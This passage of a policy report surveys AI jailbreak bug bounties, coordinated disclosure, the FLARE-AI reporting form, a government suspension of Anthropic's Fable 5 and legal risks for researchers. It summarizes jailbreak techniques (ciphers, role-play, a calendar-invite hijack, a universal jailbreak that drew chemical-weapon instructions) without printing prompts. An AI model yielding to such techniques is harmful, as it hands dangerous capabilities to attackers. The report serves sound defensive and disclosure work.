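The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for forbidden words. University researchers had described similar techniques in 2023. This is some evidence that known kinds of attack can beat a strong defense, though skilled people still needed days to adapt them.

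The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who kept triggering them. The grader wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, and it regraded the answers of the two people who had got stuck on the last level.

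Anthropic said it would use the results to improve later versions of the classifiers, but did not name a specific fix. HackerOne says the participants helped strengthen Claude's protections, which is plausible, though it has an interest in saying so. A promise to make changes is weaker evidence than Mistral's account of what it fixed and who reported it.

In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against another unreleased version of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says that participants then moved to a new program on Claude Opus 4. The maximum reward is now $35,000, more than double the 2024 reward. Anthropic's safeguards have probably become harder to beat, since the pre-launch bounty on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak.

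### What other companies pay for

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI mostly pay for flaws that an ordinary software bounty would also cover. The details below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Meta's rules, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* and xAI's security page.

| Company | What it pays for | Reward | Where jailbreak reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
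| Google | Changing a victim's data, leaking private information, stealing model parameters | Up to $20,000 | Feedback buttons in its products |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | $500 or more | Other feedback channels |
| Microsoft | Security flaws in Copilot that affect other users | $250 to $30,000 | A general reporting portal, usually without payment |
| xAI | Flaws in product security | $250 to $20,000 | A safety email address |

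Microsoft sends reports about OpenAI's models to OpenAI. A student who jailbreaks one of those models through Copilot may therefore receive no payment from either company's public bounty.

Google has explained its exclusion in more detail than the others. In December 2024, Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess.
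- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so Google might never be able to stop them all.

The first reason is convincing for rude language but not for weapons, which could harm people outside the conversation. A fixed set of dangerous questions also gives the company a way to measure impact. The second reason is a real difficulty. Anthropic pays only for "novel" jailbreaks and decides for itself which ones count. This solves the administrative problem but gives participants little protection against an unfair decision. In response to the third reason, a company can learn how much effort a jailbreak takes without eliminating all the others.

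When Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025, it still excluded jailbreaks, saying that a bounty was the wrong format for problems with a model's content. It has also said that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), arguing that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if a bounty is the wrong format, Google's feedback buttons are a poor substitute. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found no way to describe a jailbreak's method or find out what Google did with a report.

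Barton-Cooper had an even less satisfying experience with xAI. In October 2025, he emailed the company's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. xAI says in *Trust & Safety* that it takes every report seriously.

Some flaws that AI companies won't pay for may qualify for a bounty from 0DIN, a program connected with Mozilla that covers other companies' models. 0DIN recommends sending a short abstract first and promises to decide within three business days whether the flaw is in scope. Minors may be able to take part with a parent's consent.

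### How many participants come from universities

None of these companies appears to publish how many of its participants or winners come from universities. OpenAI could probably count its university applicants, since it asks for their affiliation. Anthropic named the five people who won its public test but not where they worked or studied. Meta lists the countries whose researchers earned the most in 2024 (India, Nepal and the United States), but that list covers its whole bounty program, not just AI.

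Only scattered examples show academics using AI bug bounties. The academics who hijacked Gemini with a calendar invitation reported the attack through Google's bounty, and OpenAI paid a bounty for the fine-tuning attack in *No, of course I can!*. Brown and Jaycox mention academics among the people asking Google to widen the scope of its bounty. These examples show that academics are interested in bounties, but not how many submit reports or win.

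According to Google, about one in six of the first 140 or so generative AI reports it received led a product team to make a change. If universities sent even a modest share of those reports, some of their findings probably changed a product, but nobody outside Google can tell which ones.

### A bounty or a paper

A doctoral student with 200 hours could try to win Anthropic's $35,000 bounty or write a paper about jailbreaks on a less dangerous subject.

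Anthropic's 2024 bounty and its 2025 public test produced one clearly universal jailbreak in about 6,700 hours. At that rate, 200 hours would give her about a 3% chance. Assume that Anthropic accepts her application and pays the full reward if she succeeds and nothing otherwise. Assume also that the paper would cost $340 in API fees, the earlier estimate for a modest study of a flagship model, and have a 50% chance of acceptance. If V is what a publication is worth to her in dollars, the paper is the better choice when

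0.5 × V − $340 > chance of winning × $35,000

| Chance of winning | Expected reward | Per hour | The paper is better if a publication is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,050 | $5.25 | $2,780 |
| 10% | $3,500 | $17.50 | $7,680 |
| 25% | $8,750 | $43.75 | $18,180 |

With OpenAI's $50,000 reward, a 3% chance would be worth $1,500, and the threshold would rise to $3,680.

The 3% estimate is very rough. A good student should do better than the average participant, but current classifiers are probably harder to beat than the ones in those tests. A publication is probably worth more than $2,780 to most doctoral students, because their next job depends on it. An experienced red-teamer with a 25% chance of success and no need for publications would probably prefer the bounty.

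The comparison also leaves out what happens if she fails. She can post a rejected paper online for other researchers to learn from, but a failed bounty attempt leaves her with almost nothing she can show others, because OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers and findings, and Anthropic's covers nearly everything about the program. She would need the company's permission to use the work in her thesis or discuss the details with a supervisor outside the program. Anthropic, however, may store, use and publish the data she submits indefinitely.

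Some bounties let researchers get paid and still publish. Google requires time to fix a flaw before paying for it, but Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence". The team behind the calendar attack used Google's bounty and still published a detailed paper. Students can therefore often do both when they work on hijacked assistants, but usually not when they work on biology jailbreaks.

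### The dispute over secrecy

There is a good case for secrecy about dangerous biology. If someone posts a working universal jailbreak before the company fixes it, anyone can use it. Publishing the test questions would show attackers which information the company considers most dangerous, and details of the classifiers could help them search for weaknesses.

Publishing a jailbreak can be risky even after the developer has patched the vulnerability. The jailbreak might work on another company's model, or a small variation might get past the patch, as happened with OpenAI's first filter for ChatGPT's memorized text.

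Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing too early could cause serious harm, but they object to NDAs that never expire, because coordinated disclosure usually lets the finder publish after a few months. They add that it is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Secrecy also makes disputes over severity ratings harder to settle. The company decides how severe a jailbreak is, often under a rubric outsiders cannot see, and it has a reason to play down findings that would embarrass it. A participant who thinks the rating is wrong cannot show the evidence to an independent expert without the company's consent.

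These terms may put off some of the people the companies want to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the GPT-5.5 bounty drew a largely critical response on Hacker News, a technology forum. One commenter interested in the field wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". But people who are happy with the terms have less reason to comment, and nobody has published figures on how many qualified researchers decline to apply.

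Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs that would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading rubrics and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer term, they would like a shared clearinghouse to handle the reports.

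This seems a better balance than permanent silence. A jailbreak may work on several models, which is a reason both to withhold the prompt from the public and to tell the other developers. FAR.AI already handles the jailbreaks behind its leaderboard in much this way. Anthropic allows coordinated publication in its unpaid program for cyber jailbreaks, so it evidently does not think every dangerous subject requires permanent secrecy.

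The current NDAs also make it hard to tell whether bounties lead to better safeguards. If Anthropic retrained a classifier because of a student's jailbreak, that would be strong evidence that the bounty had an effect, but the student would need the company's permission to tell anyone.

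## How flaws are reported and what happens to the reports

A researcher who finds a flaw outside a bug bounty has to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and what to publish. AI researchers have borrowed software security's standard procedure for this, coordinated disclosure. It works well for AI flaws that resemble software bugs but badly for most jailbreaks.

### The procedure for software

Suppose a student discovers that a clinic's booking software lets any patient read other patients' appointments. Coordinated disclosure would usually go like this:

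1. She reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and explains how to reproduce it.
2. They agree on an embargo, a period of up to a few months during which she keeps the details secret.
3. The maker confirms the flaw and releases a patch.
4. The maker and the student publish. The flaw typically gets a number in a public catalog, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score, so clinics know what to install and how urgently.

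The embargo protects patients while the flaw is unfixed. Its end date matters just as much, because a maker that could delay publication forever would have little reason to fix the flaw quickly.

Some cases need a go-between, for example when the same faulty code is in dozens of companies' products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has filled this role since 1988. It takes in reports, coordinates fixes among the affected companies and publishes advisories once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this arrangement prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

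There is good evidence that the procedure works for software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which outside reports improved security and greatly sped up the release of patches. US civilian agencies must now have a disclosure policy, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

### Where it fits AI badly

An embargo is supposed to end when the flaw is gone, but a jailbreak rarely disappears completely. If a jailbreak worked on 60 of 100 harmful requests before a company retrained its classifier and works on three afterward, the company and the researcher can reasonably disagree about whether it is fixed. Companies can also change a model without notice, so a researcher whose attack stops working may not know whether the company repaired the flaw.

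Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models. Suppose a researcher finds one that works on five. If she reports it only to the company she knows best and publishes once that company has a fix, she exposes the other four. If she tells all five and waits for them all to fix it, her publication date depends on the slowest. Software vendors that share code have the same problem, but CERT/CC can coordinate disclosure among them. Few AI researchers know about CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors.

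People also disagree about which flaws are serious, or are flaws at all. Nobody defends software that leaks medical appointments, but a chatbot that explains how a well-known computer virus worked could be helping a criminal or a student. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* deals with this by dividing flaws into two groups. Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI models, treats a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it meets three conditions:

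- People widely agree that the behavior is undesirable.
- Attackers could soon use it to do concrete harm.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce tells developers about these in advance, as a software researcher would. It classes most other problems with models' behavior and safeguards as behavioral flaws. Embargoes would do little good for many of these flaws. If a chatbot flatters its users into bad decisions, for instance, attackers gain almost nothing from learning about it, and an embargo would only delay the warning to users.

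The policy counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, which is sensible given the danger. But they don't fit the third condition very well, because a company can often block the reported prompt without fixing the weakness behind it.

### Three proposals from 34 authors

In March 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors from machine learning, law, security and policy published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They argued that three things keep outsiders from getting flaws fixed: AI researchers have no habit of reporting them, there are few places to send a report, and the law does not protect the people who test. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize the remedies:

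- Researchers should follow a checklist for good-faith testing and submit flaws on a standard form.
- Developers should pay bounties for a wider range of flaws and adopt legal language, which the paper supplies, that protects good-faith researchers.
- A new Disclosure Coordination Center should pass each report to every company or agency that it concerns.

The paper covers far more than security, including bad mental health advice and fake intimate images, which harm people even when nobody attacks the model. This breadth is an advantage over most bug bounties, but it would make the center's job much harder. A software coordinator mostly gets reports from people who know what a vulnerability is. A center that accepted every AI flaw would also hear from users who disliked an answer, and it would need staff to find the few urgent reports among them.

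Longpre and Appel also say that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer. This is plausible but hard to measure, because an unreported flaw leaves no record.

### Twelve forms compared

Longpre and a partly overlapping group then studied existing reporting channels. *FLARE-AI* compared 12 systems run by AI developers, security organizations and public databases of AI failures. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine offered a way to make a flaw public, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organizations.

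The forms also differed greatly in length. Here are six of the 12, along with the form that the group later built:

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| Google, AI flaws | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, security flaws | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
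| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

The last column is generous because it records whether an organization has a process for sharing reports, not how often the organization uses it. The group looked at most of the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so the survey does not cover a more open program that Anthropic started in mid-2026.

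Longer forms were not always more useful. To reproduce a flaw, developers need to know the model's exact version and whether the reporter used the website, the API or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. Only two, Google's and CERT/CC's, asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. It is strange that the others didn't ask, because a company has much less time to act if the flaw is about to become public.

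Between June and August 2025, the group also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted detail. Academics asked for separate ratings of harm to individuals and to society, because a flaw such as subtle misinformation may do little harm in one conversation but a lot across millions.

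### One report, many recipients

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced FLARE-AI, a free, open-source website for reporting AI flaws, on July 1, 2026, in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organizations can take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI is meant to replace those forms with one report.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions. One asks whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the site stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. The other two questions sort everything else into four types:

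| | Someone could exploit it on purpose | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has already happened | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

The reporter then sees only the questions that apply to that type. Once they name the affected model, the site shows the company's relevant policies and suggests recipients. They can then download the report, send it to the recipients they choose, or both. The file follows a standard format, so a recipient's software can read it without anyone retyping it. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, so a break-in would not expose a collection of working attacks.

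The paper's sample report describes an attack covered earlier, in which Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of OpenAI models through the API. The sample answers yes to both sorting questions, so it counts as an incident that has already caused harm. But OpenAI had authorized the test, so "vulnerability" would have fit better. The sample also lists only OpenAI's models, although Google had to change its API because of the same attack, and automatic routing can reach only the companies whose products the reporter names. The sample is only a demonstration, but if FLARE-AI's designers can make these mistakes, ordinary users will probably make similar ones.

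CERT/CC could correct some of these mistakes. FLARE-AI can send a report to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's specialists review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the institute's AI security response team and advised the project, says a reporter might spot a problem in one system without checking whether others share it, and her team can do that check.

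The US cybersecurity agency CISA launched its own reporting platform, VINCE-NT, in September 2026. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants CISA to act has had to report there since November 17, though CERT/CC still accepts reports through the old portal. Unless FLARE-AI connects to the new platform, a reporter who wants CISA's help will have to fill in a second form, which FLARE-AI was supposed to prevent.

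At launch, FLARE-AI delivered reports only to the few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For all others, it produced a file and a list of suggested addresses. Its developers do not appear to have published any figures on its use, so it is unclear whether it has led to any fixes. The paper's evidence comes from the consultation with experts, most of them from North America and Europe. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the developers improved the form in response to their complaints. The group has not yet tested whether people report more flaws with FLARE-AI or whether companies fix them sooner.

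### Reports that got little response

A better form will not help much if the company ignores the reports. The best-documented example is Rich Barton-Cooper's report to xAI, which got only an automated reply in October 2025. He had found the jailbreak by accident. That August, he was at the training program MATS, working on software to detect AI agents that secretly misbehave, and he wrote a prompt that made models invent realistic examples of misbehavior. In September, he realized that a few hours of changes would turn the prompt into a universal jailbreak. It worked on three of the four frontier models he tried, without being adjusted for each one.

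He had planned to publish the code but decided not to, and spent months trying to reach each affected company through official channels and personal contacts. In later tests on 179 requests about weapons and hacking, the nine most vulnerable models gave fully harmful answers at least 84% of the time, while recent Anthropic models never did. He published those results without the prompt.

Some developers fixed the problem, and others released new models that still had it. The outcome at xAI is ambiguous. Its newer Grok models resist the jailbreak much better, so the company may have acted on the report without telling the person who sent it. But the visible part of Grok's reasoning often mentioned a biological-risk flag just before Grok refused, which looks more like a broad new safeguard than a fix for one jailbreak. This is weak evidence of a change after a private report, and a short reply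 from xAI could have made it much stronger.

In *Dark LLMs* (2025), researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel describe telling major providers about a universal jailbreak and call many of the responses inadequate. The main idea behind the attack had been online for more than seven months, yet it still worked on many of the models they tested.

Knowing people at the companies helps, but only to a limited extent. Adam Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to FAR.AI but argue about how severe the flaws are, set their own timetables and never guarantee that they will act.

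Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some of the silence is deliberate. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, and someone harmed later could use that record in court. They note that OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after public criticism. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that it cares about liability, but not that any company ignores reports for that reason. Outsiders couldn't tell deliberate silence from a neglected inbox. Silence could also hurt a company in court, since a jury would judge it harshly for ignoring a warning about chemical weapons.

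### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a much less alarming report led to two of the world's strongest models being taken offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, but public accounts do not explain how.

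At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

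Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. It later tested that claim and reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its small budget model. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, wrote that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. In a passage Willison quoted, she added that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She has said that Anthropic did not pay her.

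This is a strong argument that the suspension was disproportionate. But Anthropic's description of the behavior as routine defensive work understates the failure a little. The company itself listed writing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block for ordinary users. The safeguards did fail at something they were meant to do, even if the failure gave attackers nothing new.

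Anthropic then trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often. On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

By the standards used here, the evidence of influence is about as strong as it can be, because the company itself says it built the classifier in response to the report. But the people who found the flaw worked for Amazon, a large company that also sells access to Claude, and the government had shut down the product. University groups have far less leverage. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI involved a chemical weapon and got an automated reply. Amazon's report involved something a budget model could do,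 and it led to a new classifier within three weeks. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in these the response seems to have depended much more on who read the report than on its contents.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In software, both could have pointed to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a flaw a number from 0 to 10. After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria:

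| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Other tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth: how many tasks or targets it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
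| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores sets a provisional level. Graders may raise it, for instance if the company has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they skip the other criteria and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic's example uses Log4Shell, a real flaw in a logging program that companies around the world had built into their software. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, attackers would have gained a great deal, so the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0, even if it were all over the internet and worked every time.

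If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would also be CJS-0, because other models could produce everything in the report. The scale therefore supports the position Anthropic had taken in the dispute, though that does not make the scale wrong. Comparing a jailbreak with what attackers can already do is the most sensible part of the draft, and a shared scale might have prevented a costly shutdown. But a company that drafts the rules and then applies them to its own products has a conflict of interest, so someone independent should check the scores.

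Because the score measures a jailbreak against available tools, the same jailbreak of Fable 5 would score much lower if a competitor released an equally capable model with almost no safeguards. The lower score would accurately reflect the attacker's options, but it would also let the least careful company lower the standard for all the others.

Of the scoring criteria, discoverability matters most to academics. A jailbreak scores zero on it if a trusted researcher keeps it secret, and the maximum if it is published. Published jailbreaks are more dangerous, but a company that handles the highest scores first may make a student who keeps a jailbreak secret wait longer for a fix than one who publishes it. A company could avoid this by also scoring each report as if the jailbreak had leaked, and using that score to decide how soon to fix it.

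Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's.

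Anthropic also opened a program through HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies right away. For a university group, these terms are much better than those of the biology bounties, and they solve most of the problem of shared flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that Anthropic was more open here because it was under pressure after the suspension, rather than because hacking is less dangerous than biology, and the timing supports them. A similar program for biology would need tighter rules on what people may publish, but it could still let them warn other developers.

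### What the ban meant for university groups

No university appears to have published an account of how the order affected its research. Because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, labs never had to separate their American members from the rest. A group that began testing Fable 5 on its release day would have had about three days of data before the suspension. Its later results would not have been comparable, because the model came back with a different classifier.

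The order would have been much more disruptive if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. American computer science departments have many foreign doctoral students, and a lab often runs its experiments through one shared account. A professor would have had to take foreign students off any project that used Fable 5 or stop using the model. Collaborators abroad could not have rerun the experiments. The order would also have shut out foreign researchers who find and report flaws, while a foreign criminal could have lied about their nationality or used someone else's account.

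The episode may also make researchers more reluctant to report flaws. Before June 2026, a student who found a narrow jailbreak could expect, at worst, to be ignored. Now she might reasonably worry that an official could see her report and overreact, and that she or her labmates could lose access to the model they study. Reporting privately to the company is still the right choice in most cases, but an agreed severity scale would make it less risky.

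### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to handle jailbreak reports, as CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would accept reports all year from researchers who pass an identity check, and grade each report against a shared rubric with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant government agencies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterward, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund that the companies contribute to.

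A clearinghouse for serious jailbreaks would resemble the Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and his co-authors proposed in 2025, but their center would cover all kinds of flaws and would mainly route reports. Because the clearinghouse would handle only serious jailbreaks, it could afford to hire experts to grade them. People with reports about self-harm or discrimination would still need somewhere else to send them.

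Companies in the Frontier Model Forum can privately share information about jailbreaks under an agreement the Forum arranged, but outsiders can't see how much they use it. An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a US government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. Carnegie Mellon expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to be able to feed reports into this kind of system. It is unclear whether a university researcher could report to the clearinghouse directly, and after the Fable 5 order, some foreign researchers may not want to.

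Any clearinghouse would hold a collection of working attacks, which would be very attractive to thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this by storing nothing, so it can't follow up with a company that fails to answer. Following up requires at least some record of each case, but a clearinghouse could limit the danger by deleting the full prompt once every affected company has confirmed receipt, and keeping only a description, the dates and the severity score.

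If the companies pay for the clearinghouse, they could threaten to leave when it grades their flaws too harshly. Public funding or a fixed multi-year contribution would weaken that threat.

Participation would also be voluntary unless a law required it, so a company could ignore a clearinghouse, as xAI apparently ignored an email. But the clearinghouse could publish which companies ignored it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to release regular figures for each model, including how many jailbreaks people reported, how severe they were and how long the company took to fix them. If it also recorded which reports came from universities, outsiders could count how many academic findings led to a repair, instead of inferring it from a filter that appeared a few weeks later.

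## Legal protection for good-faith testing

Researchers who jailbreak a commercial model usually break the company's rules, and some worry that they are also breaking the law. So far, the documented penalty is losing an account. Lawsuits and prosecutions are mostly a fear, but one that can still keep researchers from starting a project or publishing its results.

### Account bans

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not ask its models to do, and its terms of service make that list part of a contract. If a customer breaks the contract, the company can close the account or, in principle, sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several smaller companies prohibited much of the jailbreak research that academics had published. Some of the paper's 23 authors had a personal stake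 in this because they had worked on PAIR, the translation attack on GPT-4 or the fine-tuning attack that removed GPT-3.5's refusals.

The group knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing public-interest research. It withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how many suspensions there were or why they happened.

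The paper describes only one case, which involves the image generator Midjourney. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to sign up again. Midjourney also added a warning to its terms for customers whose knowing copyright infringement costs the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

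Southen's findings could have helped copyright holders sue Midjourney, so Midjourney's treatment of him is a poor guide to how OpenAI or Anthropic would react to a jailbreak study. Longpre and colleagues themselves describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and the published record fits that description. Many university groups sent ChatGPT hundreds of harmful requests in 2023 and still finished their papers. A ban is probably more likely now that Anthropic acts on the share of an organization's prompts that violate its rules, because almost every prompt in a jailbreak study does.

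An account ban can also disrupt unrelated research. If a lab runs all its projects through one account, a ban over a student's jailbreak study could cut off a labmate who uses the same model to analyze survey data.

Longpre and colleagues spoke informally with people who had gone ahead with safety research and heard that the uncertainty affected their choices. Some waited to see what happened to others first. Some chose milder attacks or tested text instead of images, and some showed their results only to friends. The conversations left out anyone who had given up on safety research, so the effect could be larger than it looks. As a precedent from social media research, more than 100 researchers reportedly stopped studying X in 2023 because they feared that Elon Musk would sue them.

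### Computer-misuse law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or beyond the user's authorization. Violators can face criminal charges, and companies can also sue them under the law.

It isn't clear that a jailbreak counts as unauthorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The researcher has a valid account, sends text through the normal interface and gets an answer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police sergeant who looked up a license plate in exchange for money had not exceeded his authorized access. He was allowed to use the database, even though his department's rules prohibited using it for that purpose. By the same reasoning, jailbreaking a model through a valid account is probably only a breach of contract.

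That argument gets weaker once the company has banned the researcher, because the ban withdraws its permission. It is also weaker for attacks that extract something the company never meant to release. Carlini and colleagues avoided the problem by getting OpenAI's permission before recovering the last layer of its models.

In May 2022, the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

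The policy is valuable, but it applies only to federal prosecutors. It doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from applying its own hacking law, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also covers only security research. A student who gets an email assistant to forward someone's password has clearly found a security flaw, but one who shows that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women may not have, even though the finding is important. Jailbreaks fall somewhere in between.

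In its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, asked the department to close this gap. HackerOne (2025) warned in comments to the White House science office that the policy still did not explicitly cover AI testing for problems other than security.

Longpre and colleagues do not describe any case in which an AI company sued an academic for testing a model, or in which a prosecutor charged one. The closest example they found is from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which the newspaper showed that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims in the suit, arguing in part that the newspaper had hacked its product. OpenAI was defending itself against a wealthy opponent, so this is little evidence of whether it would sue a student. But academics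 who extract training data do something very similar to what the newspaper did, and the word "hacked" could reasonably alarm them.

In ordinary computer security, companies have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against researchers, and in 2021 the state of Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who had pointed out a flaw in a state website.

Other countries often give researchers less protection. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no specific defense for good-faith security research. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords were considering an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would require only a review of whether to create one. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, reported that the committee stage began on September 1, but the amendment's outcome was not yet in the official record. Australia's computer offenses have no research defense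 either, and the bulletin found no reform under way there.

A British doctoral student who tests an American company's model may have to consider both countries' laws, and the US Justice Department's policy would not apply to a prosecution in Britain.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits people from circumventing technological measures, such as the encryption on a movie disc, that control access to copyrighted works. AI researchers worried that a court might treat a model's safeguards as such a measure, which would make every successful jailbreak a violation.

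The law lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. In the round that ended in 2024, a petition proposed an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and supporters argued that it should cover trustworthiness more broadly. Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the safe harbor paper, made the case to the Copyright Office that August, according to Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024). The Justice Department and some members of Congress also wrote in favor of protecting AI research. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) received about 50 submissions on all the new proposals that year and held three days of hearings.

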